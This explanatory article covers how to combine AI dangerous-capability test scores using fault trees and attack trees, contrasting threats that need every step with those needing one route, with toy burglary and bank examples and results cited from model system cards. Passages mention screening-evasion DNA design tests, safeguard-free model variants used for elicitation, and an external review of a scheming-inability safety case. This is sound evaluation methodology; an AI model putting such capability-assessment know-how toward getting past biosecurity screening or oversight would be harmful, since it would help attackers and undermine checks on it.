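# Combining AI capability test results when a threat needs every step or only one route

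## Threats that need every step and threats that need only one route

Dangerous capability tests measure whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as finding a flaw in widely used software or troubleshooting laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before releasing a model, and governments and outside specialists run their own. A typical test covers one ability, or *sub-capability*, rather than a whole cyberattack or the whole process of making a weapon, so somebody has to combine the results into one judgement about the threat.

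How to combine capability test results depends on what an attacker must do to cause the harm. Some harms require the attacker to succeed at every task in a series, so failing any one stops the attack. Others can come about in several ways, and the attacker needs only one. The same test results can therefore be reassuring for the first kind of threat and alarming for the second.

### Many results, one decision

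*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models. Analysts first identify plausible ways an attacker could use a model to do severe harm. They then assemble a suite of tasks that stand in for the abilities the attacker would want from the model, and measure how high it can score. They also set a threshold score at which misuse becomes a realistic prospect. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation suite as a collection of tests that serves one specific decision about risk, usually a yes-or-no decision such as whether to release the model or tighten access to it.

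Some tests put the model to work alone. Others give a person the model and look for *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success due to the model, compared with not having it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that came out with that model, has both kinds. These are some of its biology results:

| Test | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
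| Two long planning tasks on acquiring a virus | Model alone | 0.81 and 0.87 (Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable) |
| Virology questions that include images | Model alone | 0.58 (human experts averaged 0.221) |
| Designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening | Model alone | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 viruses |
| Biology experts playing the attacker | Experts with the model | Median uplift rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4 |
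| Planning exercise against a crop disease | Biologists and AI specialists with the model | 7 of 9 participants called the task impossible without the model |

These numbers have no common unit. The uplift rating is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it records the experts' opinion of how much the model helped rather than a comparison with people who worked without it. From these and other results, Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon, but that it cannot yet replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new one.

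Other developers have the same problem with different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its tests by risk area and threshold, with one set for each level of biological danger the company assesses. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out three tests that have little in common: predicting which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support, inventing new computational biology methods, and carrying out a simulated laboratory workflow.

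A model can also score low because it refuses. Testers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores, and even that version occasionally declined. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group similarly tested OpenAI's model both with its production safeguards and in a variant with no biological safeguards.

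Testers *rule out* a threat when they conclude from the results that it is not within reach, and *rule it in* when they conclude that it is. Ruling out is the usual aim. Shah and colleagues write that they would typically use such tests to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed for misuse, so no special precautions are necessary.

Capability assessments often omit the rule that leads from the results to the verdict. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made this complaint about Anthropic's assessment of a later model. He agreed with the biology verdict, but thought that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, and that nobody outside can tell how high a biology score would have had to be to change the verdict.

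### AND and OR

Safety engineers worked on a version of this problem in the early 1960s, when H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories devised the *fault tree* for the US Air Force to study how the Minuteman nuclear missile's launch control system could go wrong. Ericson (1999) dates the work to about 1961, while Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for the company's aircraft designers, gives 1962.

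A fault tree puts the one event that must not happen at the top and the events that could cause it below. Where branches meet, the engineer draws a gate. Under Boeing's rule, the engineer uses an OR gate if an event would cause the next one up by itself. Otherwise, the engineer works out which events together are necessary and sufficient to cause it, and joins those with an AND gate. For example, if a safety monitor catches a component's dangerous failures, an accident requires both the component and the monitor to fail, so the gate is an AND.

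Engineers also attach probabilities to the events. A *conditional probability* is the chance of one event given that another has happened. In one of Boeing's examples, a control fault swings an aircraft's nose sideways during take-off, and the engineer wants the chance that the controls cannot correct the swing, given that the nose has swung. Two events are *independent* if one happening does not change the chance of the other. Events are often not independent. Boeing points out that a pilot who has already lost an engine plans a more careful landing, and so copes better if the anti-skid system fails too.

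Computer security got its own version in the 1990s. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of the tree instead of an accident. In its first example, the goal is to open a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so they are joined by an OR. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires the burglar to be listening and the owner to say the combination aloud. Both are needed, so they are joined by an AND. Schneier marks each item at the bottom of the tree "possible" or "impossible" and works upwards. An OR is possible if anything beneath it is possible, and an AND only if everything beneath it is. The only possible attacks in his example are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

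For AI threats, as for the safe, a *step* is a stage that must succeed for a given route to work, and a *route* is a set of steps that together are enough to cause the harm. Cutting the safe open is a route with one step, and eavesdropping is a route with two. A threat is *conjunctive* if it needs all its steps to succeed, and *disjunctive* if any one of several routes is enough. Many threats are mixtures, with several routes that each contain several steps. Gekker and colleagues observe that most of the threats testers care about require several capabilities or at least have multiple paths to harm.

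Attack trees differ from fault trees in that an attacker looks over the options and takes the easiest, while components fail by accident. Schneier's second example is the e-mail encryption program PGP. He argued that the length of its encryption keys, which users tended to worry about, hardly mattered because an attacker could bypass the encryption by recording the victim's keystrokes. Strong evidence that one route is closed is therefore little reassurance if an easier one is open.

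### Four scores and two opposite conclusions

Suppose testers score four of a model's abilities from 0 to 1, where each score is roughly the chance that an attacker with the model would succeed at the corresponding task. The scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The minimum is 0.1, the average is 0.625 and the maximum is 0.9.

Suppose the threat is an attack on a power company that takes four steps: find a flaw in the company's software, write code that exploits it, spread through the internal network unnoticed, and shut down the equipment. The model does well on the first three steps and scores 0.1 on the last. An attacker who relies on it may get deep into the network but will then fail to shut down the equipment nine times in ten. Improving the first three scores does not help much, because even if all of them rose to 1, the chance of completing the attack would be only 0.1.

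Now suppose the same four scores are for four separate ways of stealing one file: tricking an employee out of a password, breaking into the mail server, tampering with a supplier's software update, and defeating the encryption. The attacker tricks the employee and gets the file nine times in ten. The 0.1 for defeating the encryption is irrelevant because nobody has any reason to take that route, so reporting it as the model's "weakest link" would be misleading.

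If the assessor's threshold for concern is 0.5, the same evidence puts the attack on the power company far below it and the theft of the file far above it.

The average fits neither case, although it is the figure that most people would reach for first. Replace the four scores with four scores of 0.625 and the average does not move. Yet the weakest step in the attack on the power company has gone from 0.1 to 0.625, which makes that attack much more feasible, and the best single way of stealing the file has dropped from 0.9 to 0.625. (The minimum and the maximum are only first approximations themselves. A chain of steps can be harder to complete than its hardest step, and an attacker with several routes can do better than the best one alone, by an amount that depends on how far the steps succeed or fail together.)

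Recent verdicts show both patterns. Anthropic reasons about the higher of its two biology thresholds much as one would about the power company, in that strength in some areas does not make up for serious weaknesses in others. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at choosing scenarios, planning logistics and reviewing literature. Anthropic still placed it below the threshold because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict, partly because the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying.

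OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity despite some failures in testing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recently disclosed browser flaws. In a separate evaluation by the firm Irregular, it found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. It did not break into any fully protected target or solve the 15 hardest challenges. The verdict fits better with the view that an attacker can do grave damage without breaching the best-defended targets. Under a strict weakest-link rule, those 15 failures would have kept the model below the threshold.

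### The structure of the threat and the reliability of the evidence

An assessor may disregard the 0.1 because they think the threat does not need that ability, which is a claim about what attackers have to do, or because they think the score is wrong, which is a claim about the test. People easily confuse these reasons because both lead to setting the low score aside.

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the first kind of reason with a hypothetical official who worries about software developers attacking the critical infrastructure where they work. Cyberattacks normally include scouting the target from outside, but these developers already know the network, so a model's poor score at scouting has no bearing on this threat. The score is valid in either case, but it might matter for an outsider, who could be stopped at the scouting step.

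The DNA-screening test in the table shows the second kind. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one virus in ten, but this may not indicate a weakness, because Anthropic doubts that the scores are meaningful proxies for designs that would work in a laboratory. The automatic grading may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would yield no working virus, and the company intends to drop the test. These problems don't affect whether an attacker has to get past screening. By contrast, Anthropic's statement that scarce human expertise is the limiting factor in developing new weapons is a claim about the structure of the threat, and it could be wrong even if every test in the document were flawless.

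Sometimes several scores measure the same ability. If the 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 came from four tests of a single ability, neither AND nor OR would apply. Most likely, something went wrong in the fourth test, perhaps a refusal or a broken tool. Averaging makes little sense across the steps of an attack, but it is reasonable for repeated measurements of one ability, provided that none of them is broken. Small differences between such measurements may not be meaningful. On the old version of Anthropic's virology questions, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59. After Anthropic updated the questions to suit newer models, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic treats the discrepancy as noise.

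If the 0.1 may be wrong, the testers can run the test again, try harder to elicit the ability or write a better test. If the threat may not need the ability, more testing won't resolve that doubt, but the testers can ask people who know how such attacks work. It makes sense to ask them first, because whether the 0.1 is worth rechecking depends on whether the attacker can avoid that step.

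## Drawing a threat as steps and routes

Before choosing a rule for combining scores, an assessor has to work out what the attacker must do. The work has five parts:

1. Name the harm and the attacker.
2. List the routes to the harm.
3. Break each route into the steps that it really needs.
4. At each step, look for *substitutes*, meaning anything other than the model that can supply the step, such as the attacker's own skill or a service for hire.
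5. Attach the available tests to the steps.

The safe in Schneier's article is a convenient example because burglary is familiar and the details are harmless. The burglars and their scores are fictional.

### The harm and the attacker

"Opening the safe" is too vague to assess. A better description is "someone opens the safe at a company's head office over a weekend and takes the contents". The wording determines what counts as success. If the burglar must also avoid identification, every route gains a step. If the contents lose their value on Monday morning, methods that would take longer than the weekend no longer count as routes.

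*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard, the event and the consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Capability tests measure only the hazard, so the assessor needs other sources to describe the event and the consequence.

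Which steps a threat needs depends on the attacker as well as the harm. Schneier points out that organised criminals may pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. Escaping identification may therefore be necessary for the student but optional for the criminal. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that assessments of AI misuse routinely leave assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent. He proposes that assessors describe the attacker before running any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. An assessor who picks the attacker after the tests can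 usually find one for whom the results look reassuring.

A full list of attackers and harms soon becomes unmanageable. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method that the organisation SaferAI developed using cyberattacks as a test case. They combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possibilities in their example. They then keep the combinations that have been common in the past or in which AI seems likely to matter, and drop implausible ones such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets.

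### Routes and the steps they need

Schneier finds routes by writing down the goal, thinking of every attack that would achieve it, and then treating each attack as a goal in turn. Learning the combination, for instance, gets its own list of attacks.

A step is necessary if its failure would stop the attacker from succeeding by that route. Knowing who made the safe would help someone cut it open, but they could do it without knowing, so it does not belong on the list. Murray and colleagues also leave out what they call "nice to haves". Some necessary steps can be done in more than one way. A burglar has to get into the building, for example, but could use a borrowed key or a broken window. If the difference matters, the assessor splits the route in two.

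Deciding how finely to divide a route is harder. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests, which tend to be narrow. But each division commits the assessor to a particular method. An expert judging whether a state-backed group would get into a network can draw on the record of such groups, including methods that nobody has listed. If the expert is instead asked about three specific methods, the estimate leaves out the unlisted ones. Murray and colleagues generally keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step, but they stop earlier if there are good data on how often something succeeds and little on how it succeeds.

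Developers do not always break threats down in this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a review of the companies' safety policies, notes that Meta maps the causal pathways to catastrophic outcomes, but recommends that Meta identify the individual steps more precisely, for instance with fault trees.

### Turning a tree into a list of routes

Suppose the burglar must reach the safe and open it. To open it, they can cut through the door, bribe the owner for the combination, or get the owner to say the combination aloud and overhear it. The tree for this has an AND at the top, an OR beneath it and another AND at the bottom.

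Any tree of this kind can become a plain list. At an OR, the assessor collects the routes from all the branches. At an AND, they take one route from each branch and join them, and do this for every possible combination. The burglary comes out as three routes:

- Reach the safe and cut it open.
- Reach the safe and bribe the owner.
- Reach the safe, get the owner to say the combination aloud, and overhear it.

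Each route is *minimal*, meaning that it fails if the burglar leaves out any step. Bribing the owner and also cutting the safe open would work, but that contains a shorter route that works by itself, so the assessor deletes the longer route.

Fault-tree engineers call the same idea a *minimal cut set*, which the University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines as a necessary and sufficient list of component failures. These lecture slides also show that more than one tree can represent the same system, so two assessors whose trees look different should compare their lists of routes before concluding that they disagree.

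*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) also treats a tree as a set of possible attacks, and adds a way to mark steps that must happen in a fixed order. Order does not change which steps a route needs, but it affects the estimates, because the figure for a later step should be its chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

If every step has a level on the same scale, the list gives a level for the whole threat. As with the power company and the stolen file, a route takes the level of its lowest step, and the threat takes the level of its best route:

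**threat level = maximum over routes of (minimum over the steps in each route)**

Schneier's "possible" and "impossible" labels are the special case in which every step is either 1 or 0. Leaving a redundant route on the list does no damage, because adding a step to a route can never raise its minimum. The list can get long, however. If an attack has three stages and four ways of doing each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes. The assessor can avoid writing them all out by working up the tree, taking the lowest value at each AND and the highest at each OR, which gives the same answer. (Other quantities need other operations. Schneier adds costs at an AND, for example.)

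### The attacker with the model

The level at each step should be the best of what the attacker can do, what the model can do for them, and what they can buy, because the worry is about a person who uses the model. If the assessor entered the model's own ability at every step, all three routes would score close to zero, because a language model can't walk into an office. So would almost any other threat with a physical step.

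Suppose two burglars with the same AI model are considering the eavesdropping route. One is a cleaner who works in the building, and the other is a con artist who has never been inside.

| Step | Model | For sale | Cleaner alone | Con artist alone | Cleaner, best available | Con artist, best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the owner to say the combination aloud | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
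| Overhear it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reach the safe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Lowest step** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.2** | **0.1** | **0.7** | **0.2** |

The model alone gets 0.1. The cleaner alone gets 0.2, because he can't think of a pretext that would make the owner read out the combination. The model can write one for him, which raises his level to 0.7. The model is very bad at reaching the safe, but this doesn't matter because the cleaner has a key.

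The con artist doesn't need help with the pretext. Her *bottleneck*, the step that currently limits her chance of completing the route, is reaching the safe. She can pay someone to try, which gives her a 0.2 chance of reaching it, but the model doesn't improve that chance.

The uplift from the model is therefore 0.5 for the cleaner and zero for the con artist. Anything they can buy counts both with and without the model, because they don't need the model to buy it. If the two burglars work together, they reach 0.8 without the model, so the assessor also has to decide whether the attacker is one person or a team.

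Real estimates show similar variety. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them, but neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and this pattern comes from the same uncertain estimates, but it is still a reason to be wary of drawing one tree for "the attacker" in general. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a guide to building secure servers, recommends considering several types of attacker, since a skilled intruder does not have to pay others to do the work.

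Taking the best of the three sources is only an approximation. The cleaner knows the owner and might improve the model's script, so together they could do better than 0.7. They could also do worse if he delivers the script badly or misses a mistake the model has made. Tests in which people work with the model measure their combined performance directly, and if there is a good one for a step, its result should replace the estimate.

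### From test scores to estimates

Somebody has to judge what a test score implies for a step. A score of 0.7 on a persuasion test does not mean that the owner will say the combination aloud seven times in ten, because the test may use volunteers with nothing to lose, while the owner has a safe full of valuables.

Murray and colleagues' method has six steps. The first two are choosing the scenarios and dividing them up. In the third, the researchers make estimates for each stage of an attack carried out without AI, using incident reports, historical cases and expert review. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

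In the fourth step, the researchers choose evidence for each stage of the attack by looking for the *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks) with the most tasks relevant to that stage. They accept that the match will often be imperfect.

In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark scores into probabilities. They consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty from the benchmark. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one the model can reliably solve (more than nine times in ten) and estimate the attacker's chance of success at the stage in question. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Under this procedure, called IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), the experts first work alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised figures without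 requiring agreement.

In the last step, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the result each time, so the total reflects the uncertainty about each stage. Here, Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities along a route instead of taking the lowest one.

An earlier pilot shows what the fifth step can produce. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied the stage of an attack on a large company in which criminals, having got in by deceiving an employee, create malware and get it to run. The baseline chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and 330 minutes on the hardest.

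| Help available to the criminals | Estimated chance of success at this stage |
|---|---|
| No AI | 25% |
| Models available at the time | 30–35% |
| A model that has mastered Cybench | 40–65% |

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded answers from two experts who had misunderstood the questions. The remaining experts still disagreed widely. Even a near-perfect benchmark score would leave a 25-point range for this one stage. An assessor who copies a test score into the tree as a probability therefore claims far more precision than the evidence supports.

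Completing one scenario with the full procedure can also take up to a month of part-time work from scarce experts, so Murray and colleagues have tried using language models to simulate experts. In the study of nine cyberattacks, the simulated experts predicted lower total risk than the human ones. They were also more certain of their answers, which is a drawback if the aim is a range that reflects the real uncertainty.

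### Steps that nobody has tested

Some steps will have no test. Leaving their entries blank still affects the result, because an assessor who treats a blank as zero will make the route look closed, while one who skips the step has in effect assumed that it is no obstacle. When nothing is known about what the model can do, the accurate entry for the model is a range from 0 to 1.

The assessor can then do the calculation twice, once with all the low ends and once with all the high ends. Suppose nobody has tested whether the model can write a convincing pretext. The cleaner can manage 0.2 without it, so his level at that step is between 0.2 and 1. The eavesdropping route is between 0.2 and 0.8, because overhearing the owner limits it to 0.8. If his level for cutting the safe open is 0.3 and bribery is lower, the threat is between 0.3 and 0.8. With a threshold for concern of 0.5, the missing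 test could change the verdict, so it is worth running.

The same missing test hardly matters for the con artist. She already has 0.9 at that step but she still can't get to the safe, so all her routes stay at 0.2 or below whatever the test shows.

Some blanks are reasonable. Murray and colleagues don't estimate the model's effect on a stage that already has a better than 85% chance of success without AI, because there is little room for improvement. The entry for such a stage is its high starting value, not zero.

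The assessor often knows something, but too little for a precise figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands for these cases, such as orders of magnitude. It also criticises current practice for selective testing and undocumented assumptions, which leave many pathways unexamined. Putting a range in every empty box at least makes the gaps visible, but only for routes already on the list.

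### Missing routes and needless steps

Leaving out a route can only lower the maximum, and adding a needless step can only lower a minimum, so both mistakes can make the threat look smaller than it is. Leaving out a necessary step has the opposite effect and may cause a false alarm. Testers usually hope to rule a threat out, so mistakes that understate it are the ones to look for first.

In Schneier's example with costs, bribery is the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, at $20,000. If the company raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the burglar would presumably hire thugs to threaten that person instead. An assessor who had not thought of threats would overestimate the protection.

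As a precaution, engineers can add a *leak* term for success by any route they have not modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, but they acknowledge that they have not covered every route and that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past.

Even when people include such an entry, they tend to make it too small. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a tree of reasons why a car won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine, mischief and all other problems. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the procedure in *Facts vs. Fears*. Participants estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. Some saw a version with three branches missing, along with a warning that the named categories probably did not cover everything. If they had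 allowed for the missing branches, their estimate for "other" would have grown by the share that people with the full tree gave to those branches.

| Participants | Missing branches | What "other" should have been | What they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

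The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average but still missed almost 60% of what the researchers had removed. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Assessors most need to avoid this error, because it makes an incomplete list reassuring. In later experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

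These were quick judgements about cars, and a team that spends weeks on a threat may do better. But the mechanics saw these problems every day, while nobody has much experience of attackers with advanced AI. Slovic and colleagues also collected real cases in which experts overlooked a path to disaster. For instance, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

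The way a tree is drawn can distort judgement even when nothing is missing. *Fault Trees* also reports that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches, though adding detail to some branches had little effect. An assessor who splits one route in two, as with the borrowed key and the broken window, may therefore give it too much weight.

Schneier suggests giving the finished tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Given how little the mechanics noticed, it is probably better for the second person to draw their own tree before seeing the first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* similarly recommends that outside reviewers analyse the risk pathways themselves, compare their analysis with the developer's and assess the impact of any differences. Google DeepMind had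 argued that a model would need two particular abilities to cause severe harm, and the reviewers drew their own pathways partly to test whether that account was complete.

A second tree, drawn by someone else, can also show that a step is unnecessary by including a workable route without it. An assessor who has spent a week studying the lock may come to think that every burglar needs the combination, and overlook that a metalworker would probably try to cut through the door.

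## Choosing between minimum, maximum, product and average

Once every step in the tree has a number, the assessor needs one operation for each AND and another for each OR. The choice depends on what the numbers mean. A 0.7 might be a chance of success, a level of ability or a share of questions answered correctly, and these combine differently.

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) gave Schneier's trees a mathematical basis. According to the paper, the nature of a quantity usually determines how to combine its values, so the analyst's creativity goes into finding good values for the steps at the bottom of the tree. For example, an attacker pays for every step of a route but needs only one route, so the analyst adds costs at an AND and takes the lowest at an OR.

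Ordinary questions are often too vague to determine which operations to use. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, give the example "What are the costs?", which doesn't specify who pays or whether the answer should be the lowest, highest or average cost. Questions about time also need to specify whether steps happen in sequence or at once, because sequential steps take the sum of their times, while simultaneous steps take as long as the slowest. "How likely is the attack?" is vague too, because the attacker might try only the best route or work through all of them.

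### One bank robbery, five calculations

*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) uses a small attack tree for robbing a bank. The robber must get into the building, either by sneaking or by breaking in, and must also open the vault. The times below are from the paper, and the other figures are fictional.

| | Sneak in | Break in | Open the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
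| Time in minutes | 30 | 5 | 60 |
| Skill required, from 1 to 10 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Robber's score, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The score could be a chance of success or a capability level, so it appears in three of the five calculations:

| What the number means | At an AND | At an OR | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success by the likeliest route | Multiply | Take the highest | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
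| Chance of success if the robber tries both ways in | Multiply | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure | 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.36 |
| Capability level | Take the lowest | Take the highest | 0.5 |
| Skill required | Take the highest | Take the lowest | 6 |
| Cost, or time for steps done in turn | Add | Take the lowest | 65 minutes |

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) includes the pairs for skill, cost and the most likely route in a longer table. Maximum and minimum swap between capability and skill because capability belongs to the attacker and required skill belongs to the task. A robber who breaks in needs a skill of 6 because the vault is the hardest step on his route. If an assessor rates the difficulty of each step and then takes the minimum along a route, as though the ratings measured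 ability, the result is the difficulty of the easiest step, which doesn't show whether the attack is feasible.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success is correct if the steps succeed or fail independently, or if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) therefore uses conditional probability in its rule for AND.

For capability tests, the most important choice is between the minimum and the product, and it depends on whether a score measures a level of difficulty or a chance of success. If 0.9 is a level, the attacker reliably completes every task up to that difficulty, so they can still complete a chain of ten such steps. If 0.9 is the chance of completing each step, ten independent steps all succeed only 35% of the time, although the minimum is still 0.9. Real test scores usually mix the two. A model might score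 0.7 because it always solves the easiest 70% of the tasks or because it solves each task seven times in ten, and testers can find out which by running the same tasks repeatedly.

The best route also depends on which quantity the assessor is comparing. Sneaking in has a 30% chance of success and takes 90 minutes, while breaking in has a 15% chance but takes only 65 minutes and requires less skill. An assessor who reports a 30% chance of success alongside a time of 65 minutes has described a robbery that neither route makes possible.

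### When the answer depends on the drawing

Two assessors can draw the same threat differently, and a sound rule should give them the same answer. For the bank, one assessor might pick the quicker way in and then add the vault: min(30, 5) + 60 = 65. Another might write out both robberies in full and compare them: min(30 + 60, 5 + 60) = 65. They agree because adding 60 to the lower of two numbers is the same as adding 60 to both and then taking the lower. In general, for a step x and two alternatives y and z, the rule should satisfy

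**x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z)**

An assessor needs one operation to combine the steps that a route requires and another to combine alternative routes. If the first distributes over the second, and the order and grouping of the values do not affect either result, mathematicians call the pair a *semiring*. The assessor can then work from the bottom of the tree to the top in one pass and get the same answer as from the full list of routes, provided that no step appears in two places. Minimum for steps with maximum for routes satisfies the distributive condition, and so does product with maximum.

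Mauw and Oostdijk also give a plausible rule that breaks the condition. It is meant to calculate the cost of defending against every attack. Blocking one step stops an attack, so the rule adds up the cost of blocking the cheapest step in each. Suppose the bank can prevent sneaking in for $10,000 and breaking in for $20,000, or secure the vault for $25,000. Working up the tree, the assessor compares $30,000 for blocking both ways in with $25,000 for the vault, and gets $25,000. Working from the list of robberies, they take the cheapest step in each and get $10,000 + $20,000 = $30,000. The bank needs only $25,000, because a secure vault stops both robberies.

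The "at least one" rule has the same defect. When the assessor calculates up the tree, the robber who tries both ways in succeeds with probability 0.36. When the assessor uses the list of routes, the two robberies have chances of 0.30 and 0.15, which gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.405. This is too high because it counts the vault as a separate, independent attempt for each way in. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that the chance of at least one success isn't a semiring measure, but that the assessor can still calculate it from the bottom up. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore apply it to the tree, not the list.

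Even a sound rule can give the wrong result when the same step appears in two places. Suppose a burglar needs to get through a front door and then into an office. Picking the lock costs 3 at the front door and 4 at the office, while stealing a keycard that opens both costs 2. (The costs, but not the doors, come from an example by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues.) Working up the tree adds the cheaper option for each door and gives 2 + 2 = 4, but the burglar steals the card only once, so the true cost is 2. Repeating a step doesn't cause this error with capability levels, because the minimum of a number and itself is the same number.

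Ranges need similar care. In an example by Dang and colleagues, a robber can either sneak in, which takes no time, or break in, which takes 5 minutes, and must then open the vault. If the vault takes either 50 or 60 minutes, it takes the same time however the robber got in, so the quickest robbery also takes either 50 or 60 minutes. An assessor who uses 60 minutes for the vault after sneaking in but 50 after breaking in will compare 60 with 55 and get 55, which is not the quickest time in either case.

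### From the minimum to the maximum

*Aggregation as Unsupervised Learning and its Evaluation* (2021) sorts rules by where their results can fall. A conjunctive rule never gives more than the lowest input, a disjunctive rule never gives less than the highest, and an averaging rule gives something in between. Minimum and maximum sit on the borders. Here is what the common rules do with the 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 of the power company and the stolen file:

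| Rule | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiply the scores | 0.05 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.1 |
| Harmonic mean | Divide the number of scores by the sum of 1/score | 0.29 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the n scores and take the nth root | 0.47 |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by their number | 0.625 |
| Maximum | Take the highest score | 0.9 |
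| At least one | 1 minus the product of (1 − score) | 0.995 |

Everything from the minimum to the maximum belongs to one family, the *power mean*:

**power mean = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)**

The power mean with exponent p gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the minimum as p becomes very negative, and the maximum as p becomes very large. Lowering p makes low scores count for more. *BACON* (2025) describes a similar parameter, called "andness", which ranges from pure OR to pure AND in a system of graded logic for decision-making.

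The methods on this scale differ in *compensability*, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains as the possibility of offsetting a deficit in one dimension with outstanding performance in another. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation. If the 0.1 score falls by 0.02, raising the 0.7 score by 0.02 makes up for it. The geometric mean allows only partial compensation, because the 0.7 would have to rise by 0.175, to 0.875. With the minimum, no increase in the 0.7 would make up for the fall.

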